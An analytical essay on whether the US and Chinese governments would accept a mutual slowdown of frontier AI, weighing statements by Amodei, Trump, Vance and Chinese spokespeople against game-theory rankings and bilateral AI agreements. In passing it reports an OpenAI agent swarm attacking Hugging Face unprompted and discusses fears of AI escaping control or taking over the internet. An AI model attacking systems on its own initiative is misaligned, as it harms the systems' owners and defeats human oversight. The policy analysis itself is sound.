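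The same institute organized the October 2025 statement. Its signers called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. The very short statement did not say who would enforce the ban. Neither Washington nor Beijing adopted it. A government interested mainly in putting AI into factories would have lost little by endorsing the ban, so Beijing's inaction is slight evidence against the idea that it would gladly give up superintelligence. But governments seldom endorse campaigners' petitions, even ones they partly agree with.

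The best-known American answer to calls for a pause came between these two proposals. In May 2025, Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* ("JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies") whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI.

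Vance was describing S, the payoff from holding back while the other side races, and he plainly thought it was worse than both sides racing. That counts against chicken but fits the other three games. To tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to ask Vance whether he would pause if China were certain to pause too.

His uncertainty is a little informative. In Paris three months earlier, he had seemed to suggest that strict rules would be worse than a race even if every country adopted them. If the vice president had firmly believed that, he could have told Douthat no. Instead, he cited China's likely conduct as the obstacle, which leaves room for a deal. But if he meant "enslaved" at all literally, the deal would need extremely good inspections. In the earlier stag-hunt example, when being cheated was ruinous, a government would hold back only if it was about 95 percent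 sure its rival would hold back too.

### What Amodei asked for

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked for "pacing," a weaker measure than a pause. Companies would keep training models but would have time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He had changed his mind since 2023 for two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and could soon advance too fast for anyone to control. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

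Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Finally, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

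Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's rule that any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. To protect the lead, he wanted the United States not to sell China AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted tighter security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

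Amodei's reason was that if China won, its projects would run the risks that American companies were "carefully preventing," and that if China escaped those risks, it could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz adds that American companies were not preventing that risk very carefully either, as OpenAI's recent disclosures had shown.

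Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he says AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats AI as a weapon the state controls. Amodei could answer that he covers both cases, since he thinks China might either lose control of its AI or keep control and use it. The contradiction matters more for judging what an American victory is worth. If AI is likely to escape control, winning is worth less to the United States too, which is the main argument for ranking mutual restraint above winning alone. Amodei's passage on China makes a Chinese victory look worse but does not mention how an American victory might harm the United States.

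Amodei called for mutual restraint only in the last part of his plan. Most of the rest was a slowdown that American companies could risk while China carried on, because they were ahead of China.

### Washington's replies

On September 13 reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. According to the Associated Press story *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he answered that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He conceded that "we can put guardrails," but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen." The next day, in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the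 world, according to Garekar.

Trump turned down a slowdown because he wanted to keep a lead, which would suggest that he ranked winning above restraint (T > R) if he had a mutual slowdown in mind. But the question, as Superville and Tang report it, was about the industry and did not mention a Chinese slowdown. If he was thinking of the United States slowing down alone, he showed only that P > S, as Vance had. He also turned down a plan designed to preserve the American lead. That suggests he saw little to gain from slowing down at all, as one would expect from someone who did not believe in the danger.

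A government that sees no danger of losing control of AI will want to win, and if it also expects a pause to delay AI's benefits, it is in deadlock. Trump later called AI "almost completely good," so deadlock may best describe his position in September.

A president who thinks the danger is a hoax therefore ranks winning alone above mutual restraint (T > R), as does one who accepts the danger but still wants the lead. A bad enough accident might change the first president's ranking, but the second would have less to learn from it.

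Some evidence suggests that Trump's disbelief was real. Stanciuc reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he did not invent the objection to answer Amodei. But his administration did take at least one AI danger seriously. In June, according to Garekar, it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Trump seems to believe that people could misuse AI dangerously, but not that AI could escape human control. It is also possible that he wanted to win and found it convenient to disbelieve in anything that might stop him.

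Superville and Tang also report Trump's view that winning would help to address the risks. If he meant that an American victory would be safer than a truce, he was saying outright that winning alone is better than mutual restraint (T > R). He may instead have meant that it would be safer than a Chinese victory (T > S), and almost everyone in Washington would agree. That second view would be an instance of Tan's saviour premium, which raises the trust a government needs but does not put winning above mutual restraint.

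David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and the co-chairman of a White House science council, addressed his reply to the companies. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." He supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

Sacks probably expected America's leading companies not to stop and was daring them to prove that they meant what they said. Taken literally, his words meant he was content for them to stop while China's companies went on, the outcome that Vance feared and that Trump said would lose the contest. The dare is a fair use of the reasoning about costly signals, since a company that slowed down to its own disadvantage would be more believable than one that asked everybody to slow down. But a company can be sincere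 and still refuse to stop alone. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the same dilemma that month in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expects AI to take over his specialty, writing the low-level code that runs models on chips, within a year or so. He keeps working on AI because if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway.

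Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. On social media, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He offered this as a reason for suspicion, but if regulation would ruin the companies, their asking for it is good evidence that they are frightened. Sacks thought they would profit, because rules would hold back newer competitors and slower progress would reduce their exposure to lawsuits. On his account, the companies lost nothing by issuing warnings, so the warnings were weak evidence of fear. Sacks's explanation gives a better reason for suspicion, though it does not show that the warnings are false.

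Leaders in Congress were more willing to acknowledge a danger. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away," but was unwilling to "lose our edge in the global competition" with China. Disbelief in the danger alone therefore can't explain his resistance to a slowdown. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted to slow the pace of development and did not make this depend on China in the remarks that Superville and Tang quote. Neither proposed concrete steps.

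The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, went furthest. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

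Unlike the call for a coordinated slowdown, the bill raises the question of whether the United States should stop even if China does not. In the calculation for loss of control, the answer is always no, because a race gives each side an even chance of winning and stopping alone lets the other side win. A legislator who supports the ban without a Chinese promise needs different assumptions, such as that China might follow the American example, or that Chinese laboratories might take much longer to reach superintelligence without American work to learn from. If either is likely enough, stopping first lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and stopping alone (S) can be better than both sides racing (P). Nixon seems to have ranked the outcomes that way for biological weapons, but the armed forces did not much want the weapons he gave up. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would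 "control and stifle" AI, which leaves little doubt that he would oppose the bill.

### Beijing's replies

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on September 14 to the American executives' call for a slowdown, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI."

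Guo's reply did not mention the speed of AI development, so it was not necessarily a refusal to slow down. "Fear-mongering" could refer to Amodei's warnings about runaway AI or about China. "Confrontation" fits only the warnings about China, and so does the appeal for openness, since Amodei wanted to cut China off from American chips. Guo may have been rejecting only the passage on China. But a spokesperson whose government badly wanted a slowdown could have welcomed that idea and criticized only the passage on China.

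The tone was milder the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control." He added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had released on the day of his first answer.

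Beijing had probably not changed its mind overnight. The second journalist had asked how China assessed the risks of AI as well as what it thought of a slowdown, so Guo had a reason to talk about risk. His words also closely follow Xi's earlier sentence in Shanghai about loss of control, in which Xi did not call for a slowdown.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. Six days later he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, but not a pause by the United States alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He put the chances of China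 joining at "very low" and added, "but we should try" (*Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026).

This led to the most direct public question the Chinese government is known to have received on the subject. On December 8, a journalist told the spokesperson Mao Ning what Amodei had said and asked whether China agreed to a coordinated slowdown (协同放缓), according to 张's report for the state-run *Global Times*, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (2026).

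Mao said that China had noted the remarks but did not answer yes or no. She said that AI should develop in ways that benefit humanity, that regulators should judge carefully how strict to be, and that governments should promptly improve their measures against loss of control. She added that China supported practical cooperation, a global framework with broad backing, and in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums.

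This mostly repeated Guo's September answer, without the complaint about fear-mongering. A government in deadlock would have good reason to evade the question, because an outright no would make it look reckless to the countries it hopes to lead on AI governance. But a government that wanted a deal might also evade it. It would not want to accept a rival company's terms at a press briefing, especially when the executive proposing them was also calling for tighter limits on China's chip supply. The answer should therefore barely change an estimate of Beijing's preferences.

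China's reference to the United Nations may be more revealing. A few companies in two countries build most frontier models, and a treaty among nearly 200 governments would take longer to write than an agreement between two, so a government that wanted restraint quickly would presumably approach Washington first. China may favor the United Nations because it has more support there, and so a stronger bargaining position, than it would have in a deal on American terms.

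Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that Chinese technologists and policy specialists, like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but have not rejected it. If Beijing later softens its official position, it will have people at home who have already thought about how a slowdown could work.

### A slowdown that keeps China second

Guo's complaint about confrontation fits a suspicion that Amodei was trying to lock in an American lead, though Guo did not accuse him of that. Amodei had given grounds for the suspicion by promising in his essay that companies could slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI." Four months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and had warned that little time was left to set the terms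 of the competition. A Chinese official who read both would have reason to think that Anthropic's goal was to keep the American lead and that it was using safety to argue for that goal.

An American slowdown alone would shrink the lead over China. Suppose, purely for illustration, that American companies are nine months ahead and give up six months of progress to make their models safer. If China carries on at full speed, the lead falls to three months. If chip controls and the crackdown on distillation also delay Chinese companies by six months, the lead stays at nine months, so these measures cancel the concession that the slowdown makes to China.

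A matched slowdown would also keep the U.S. lead at nine months. Both sides would be safer, but the United States would still expect to finish first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, the value of mutual restraint (R) is 0.88 for a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning and 0.12 for the country behind.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. Washington would give up the throttling in exchange for Chinese pacing. The earlier deadlock table, in which a government gets 4 from winning alone, 3 from an open race, 2 from a truce and 0 from holding back alone, can illustrate how such a threat could work. If throttling lowers China's payoff by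 1.5 whenever it races, winning alone falls to 2.5 and the open race to 1.5, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. If throttling lowers it by 2.5, they fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and a truce becomes China's best outcome.

Throttling China gives Beijing a reason to sign a deal only if Beijing believes the throttling will stop once it signs. Chip controls are one possible way to throttle China, but Amodei wants them in order to keep the lead, and a government with that goal would be reluctant to lift them in exchange for China's restraint.

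Keeping China behind could also make the race more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before the American advantage became permanent.

If Beijing rejected a slowdown on these terms, that would show it preferred an open race to a pause that kept it in second place. It might still accept equal limits on both sides, or a pause that came with access to chips. Liu's blog post suggests that some people in China object more to who would be in charge than to slowing down. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He was speaking for himself, not for Beijing, but an official could easily share his distrust.

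### The offer that neither government has made

Private citizens and members of Congress made all of these proposals. The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI and its risks, including at the White House summit that September, but there is no public record of either ever offering the other a verifiable pause on frontier AI.

The replies are a poor test of preferences because neither Trump nor Guo was responding to a proposal that specified which activities would stop, at what level, who would inspect, and what would happen to the chip controls. A government could object to any of these terms and still want a truce. Verification would be especially hard to settle. According to Stanciuc, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the American government in July 2026 to build the means to pace development, which implies that it did not yet have them. Even a government that preferred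 mutual restraint to winning alone would refuse a pause if it could not check that its rival was complying.

A conditional offer would carry little risk for a government. If Washington offered to pause once inspectors confirmed that China had paused, it would never have to hold back alone. So Amodei can think China will probably refuse and still be right that trying is worthwhile, at least for a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race. The risk is mostly political, since an American president might look weak for asking and a Chinese leader might look frightened.

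The absence of an offer is weak evidence against a stag-hunt ranking, in which a country prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. Using the invented percentages from earlier, it lowers the estimated chance of that ranking from 30 percent to 21 for the United States, which leads, and to about 27 for China, which trails. Both estimates should fall by less if inspections are not yet good enough for anyone to offer them in good faith.

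In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries could agree in advance on warning signs and on enforceable brakes to apply when those signs appear. Wagman thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That fits a stag hunt well, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing even if the other holds back, so the brakes would also have to make racing a bad choice.

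A bolder plan would come closer to testing whether the two countries prefer mutual restraint. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone could not provide enough time.

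If the United States paused first, China would briefly have the chance to race while its rival held back. If Beijing could confirm that the pause was real, and stopped too while it still had time to overtake, it would be choosing mutual restraint (R) over winning alone (T). That would be much stronger evidence of its preference than any spokesperson's statement. If China kept going, its preferences might fit the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, or it might doubt that the Americans had really stopped. How much the United States lost would depend on the length of the pause. If the pause was much shorter than the American lead, the United States would still be ahead even if China kept going.

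Anthropic's own steps are too small to show that it prefers restraint to winning. AsiaOne reports that they include a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to help build the next one. A company determined to win could easily wait two weeks, and Beijing has no way to check that Anthropic is waiting.

Amodei thinks China is more likely to slow down without a negotiated pause. In the scenario he finds more realistic, democracies constrain China with export controls and better security, while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. The Party would then be holding back for its own reasons, whatever the United States did, so Washington could get some Chinese restraint without a deal but would learn little about whether Beijing would keep one.

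## Agreements between the United States and China

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have reached several agreements on AI. An agreement can be better evidence of what a government wants than a speech, if keeping it means giving something up. These agreements require the two governments to give up very little. They commit both sides to talk about AI, warn each other of accidents and keep people in charge of certain military decisions, but they do not limit the frontier models either country may build.

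| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What either side gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views; concern about China's misuse of AI | Exchange of views; objection to American technology restrictions | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Nothing it was known to want |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Strategic stability, and a list of deals | Strategic stability, as a doctrine for the relationship | No AI activity that either side announced |
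| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military action | AI should stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions | Unclear |

### Talks in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American team, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. American officials said beforehand that they expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over US controls on technology exports.

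Both governments called the talks constructive, but the summaries they published afterwards show that they brought different complaints. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side changed the conduct that the other had complained about. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

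Attending the Geneva talks is almost no evidence of how either government ranked the outcomes, because even a government that preferred a race to mutual restraint would send a delegation to find out what its rival was worried about.

### The 2024 nuclear pledge

Biden and Xi met again on November 16, 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The two leaders had never jointly taken this position, and the two governments' readouts used nearly the same words.

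The pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out AI that watches for incoming missiles, judges whether an attack is real or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still formally control the decision, even without time to question the recommendation.

The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and nobody inspects for compliance. Inspections would be very hard to arrange because launch systems are among the most secret things either country owns, and anyone allowed to search their software for AI would also learn how to attack it. The other side might discover a violation only after a launch, and by then diplomatic embarrassment would hardly matter.

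The United States gave up nothing by making the pledge. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had taken the same position. China had made no such declaration, so the pledge added to its public commitments. But the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself, and it is hard to imagine a party leader wanting to hand the most important military decision to software.

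Securing this promise took a surprising amount of work, given how little it demanded. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations. The United States was also struggling to get China to discuss nuclear weapons at all. The two countries had held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended further talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

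China's arsenal was much smaller than the American one and growing quickly, so it had reason to avoid any talks that might lead to limits or inspections while it was behind. It may also have seen its agreement as something to trade. Its reluctance probably doesn't mean that it wanted to automate its launches. The delay is still discouraging for anyone who hopes for a pause on frontier AI. If two governments need months to agree on something that both were apparently doing anyway, they will need much longer to agree on something that requires sacrifices.

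### Why a government that wants to win would sign

A government determined to win the AI race had good reason to make this pledge. It could still train models of any size and use them in its economy, its intelligence agencies and nearly all of its armed forces. Letting AI launch nuclear weapons would bring it no closer to winning, and a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction.

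A small calculation with invented numbers shows which rankings might explain the pledge. Suppose each country decides whether to automate its nuclear launches. An automated system on either side could start a war by accident, so each one makes both countries worse off by 1 unit. A country that automates also gains something, because it can respond faster to an attack.

| Gain from automating | R | T | P | S | Result |
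|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1 | Each holds back whatever the other does |
| 0.6, or 1.3 if the rival also automates | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If the gain is only 0.2, neither country needs a pledge, because each would hold back anyway, as Nixon did with biological weapons. If speed becomes more valuable once the rival has it, the game can become a stag hunt. Each country then needs to be about 43 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself, and a believable pledge could help. If the gain is 1.5, a country does best by pledging restraint and then automating in secret.

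Washington and Beijing are probably in the first situation for now, since neither has shown any wish to automate. They could end up in the second, because American defense officials think China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Its leaders would then have much less time to decide, since they would have to act before the incoming missiles land. The pledge could therefore matter more in ten years than it did in 2024.

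In all three cases both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation (R > P), so the pledge fits a shared fear of accidental nuclear war. Unlike Vance's fear of Chinese AI, that fear extends to a country's own systems, so it affects T as well as S. The pledge doesn't show a similar preference about frontier AI, because the break-even risk depends on how the harm compares with the prize, as in the earlier calculation for loss of control. Automated launch offers hardly any prize. If an accidental war would be 999 times as bad as the gain is good, a chance above one in a thousand is enough to put restraint first. The prize for superintelligence could be enormous, and Trump has called the danger a hoax. A leader could therefore make the nuclear pledge sincerely and still want to win the race for superintelligence.

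Suppose we estimate a 30 percent chance that a government prefers mutual restraint on frontier AI to winning alone. If 95 percent of governments with that preference would make the nuclear pledge, and 90 percent of those without it would too, then seeing a government make the pledge would raise our estimate to about 31 percent.

Analysts who value the pledge as a first step make the more modest argument that it gives officials an agreed sentence to build on. Officials can now ask what human control requires, whether it extends to warning systems, and how much time a person needs to make a real decision. These questions are all harder than the one the presidents answered. A general who opposes automation can also cite the pledge when arguing with colleagues who favor it.

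### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and people expected the leaders to discuss AI safety, among other subjects. The main result was a phrase describing what the two countries would build, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two readouts and found that the governments meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity." Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine about how the two powers should treat each other.

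The meeting's effect on AI is unclear. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for consultation would achieve. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and concluded that strategic competition was unchanged.

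AI became more prominent in planning for the next summit. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection would top the agenda when Xi came to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. Their reaction shows that offering restraint is politically risky, because a government that asks for talks on AI can look as if it is losing.

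The AI talks began in New York on September 20, a few days before Xi's visit, during a trade meeting between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence, at the end. China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

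Putting AI under the trade talks leaves it to officials who know more about tariffs than about how a model might escape control. It also means either side could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on trade issues such as soybeans. But a deal that exchanged Chinese restraint for access to American chips, as Salib's plan might require, would need people with authority over trade.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

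At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these as its seventh item. The list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list leaves out this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the difference shows that one government may announce an agreement that the other does not acknowledge.

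A larger disagreement was over what the dialogue was for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," and rejected a "globalist scheme of control." On September 28, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough as a framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun answered that China was willing to keep talking with the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Neither statement rules out a limit that applies only to the two countries, but Guo's answer suggests that China would want more countries to have a say in the rules.

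The incident channel is more concrete than the dialogue, but the governments have left most of it undefined. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Stan notes that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notice each side would give. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not publicly explained by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

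These gaps would matter in a real emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company might not find out for days, and might then not want to tell the US government. Washington would have to decide whether to alert Beijing before it understood the incident, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. An agreed threshold and a named contact on each side would help with both decisions.

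Neither side had to change its AI plans to agree to any of this. At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's version of *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He could consistently accept the channel, because a warning about an accident does not slow AI development. A government could also break the agreement with little risk by staying silent, since its rival might never find out. Keeping it could be riskier, because an honest alert exposes a weakness and perhaps an unreleased capability.

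Bessent said in a speech in New York on November 10 that the talks would cover sharing methods for testing models and setting up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide." The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

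Sharing test methods could be the most useful part. Any agreement to stop at a certain level of capability would need a test that both sides trusted to show when a model had reached it. American and Chinese experts could start developing such tests without first agreeing on a limit. But a government that only wanted to make its own models safer, or to learn how its rival measures progress, would want these exchanges too.

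So far the dialogue seems to have met once, in New York, before the summit that formally established it. Both governments called the November session the "next exchange," which implies that they counted the September talks as the first. China's list scheduled the session for November, and the White House promised it by November, but it had not taken place as of November 17. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, with Bessent present, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. Unless officials met quietly, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves.

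### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. They held hands and briefly hugged, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. These would be different rules. If a general sent a swarm of drones across a border and the drones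 then chose their own targets, the third rule would permit it because a human launched the operation. The first would forbid it unless a human also took part in the targeting decisions, and whether the second would forbid it depends on what counts as a major action.

The narrowest version would change very little. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" while permitting autonomous weapons. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. Both governments could therefore still build the weapons they had planned after agreeing that a human must launch a major operation. The broadest version would require each military to give up speed in combat that it might badly want.

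China has not publicly confirmed any version. In Xinhua's summary, which does not mention military decisions, Xi asks for coordination to keep AI under human control. He may have regarded military decisions as part of that general principle, or preferred not to commit the Chinese military in public. Bessent may also have overstated how definite the conversation was. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

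In that respect the understanding is weaker than the 2024 pledge, which both governments published in matching words. If China later handed a major military decision to AI, it could deny having promised anything, so it would lose even less by breaking the understanding than by breaking the pledge.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is also broader than the pledge. A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, so Trump has in effect renewed what Biden agreed to and extended it to conventional war. That is mildly encouraging. Patell and Guest worry that a change of leader can undo a government's reassurances, but this one seems to have survived a bitter change of administration, perhaps because it requires so little.

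In the same interview, Bessent said the understanding that a human must be involved in launching a major military operation had "nothing to do with competition." He also said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

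The two remarks are consistent because they concern different activities. But the first is true only if neither military would gain by removing humans from such decisions. If automation made an army faster and more effective, a promise to keep humans involved would matter a great deal to competition, and keeping it would be a sacrifice. Bessent's description implies no such sacrifice, which is a good reason to regard the understanding as weak evidence of a preference for restraint.

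His second remark comes close to directly comparing winning with mutual restraint on frontier AI. If an American lead is the *best* defense against dangerous Chinese models, it must be better than an agreement in which both countries stop building dangerous models. Taken literally, that means T > R. But the wording is Reuters's paraphrase, and Bessent may have been comparing a lead only with falling behind. He may also have assumed that China would never keep such an agreement, in which case he was expressing distrust rather than ranking the two outcomes.

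### Can small agreements lead to larger ones?

Optimists argue that two governments in a stag hunt need evidence about each other, and that small agreements supply it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Some analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought modest steps might lead to deeper ties as the technology spread, but considered substantial cooperation unlikely soon.

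The incident channel could do this better than the pledges, because each serious incident would test the other side's honesty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of governments with the stag-hunt ranking would promptly report an embarrassing accident, and that 50 percent of other governments would. One honest report would raise the estimated chance that a government has the stag-hunt ranking from 30 percent to 41 percent. Three independent reports would raise it to 64 percent, just short of the two-thirds confidence required in the first stag-hunt example. If the government hid an accident and its rival found out, the estimate would instead fall from 30 percent to 15 percent. Using the channel would therefore be far more informative than agreeing to set it up.

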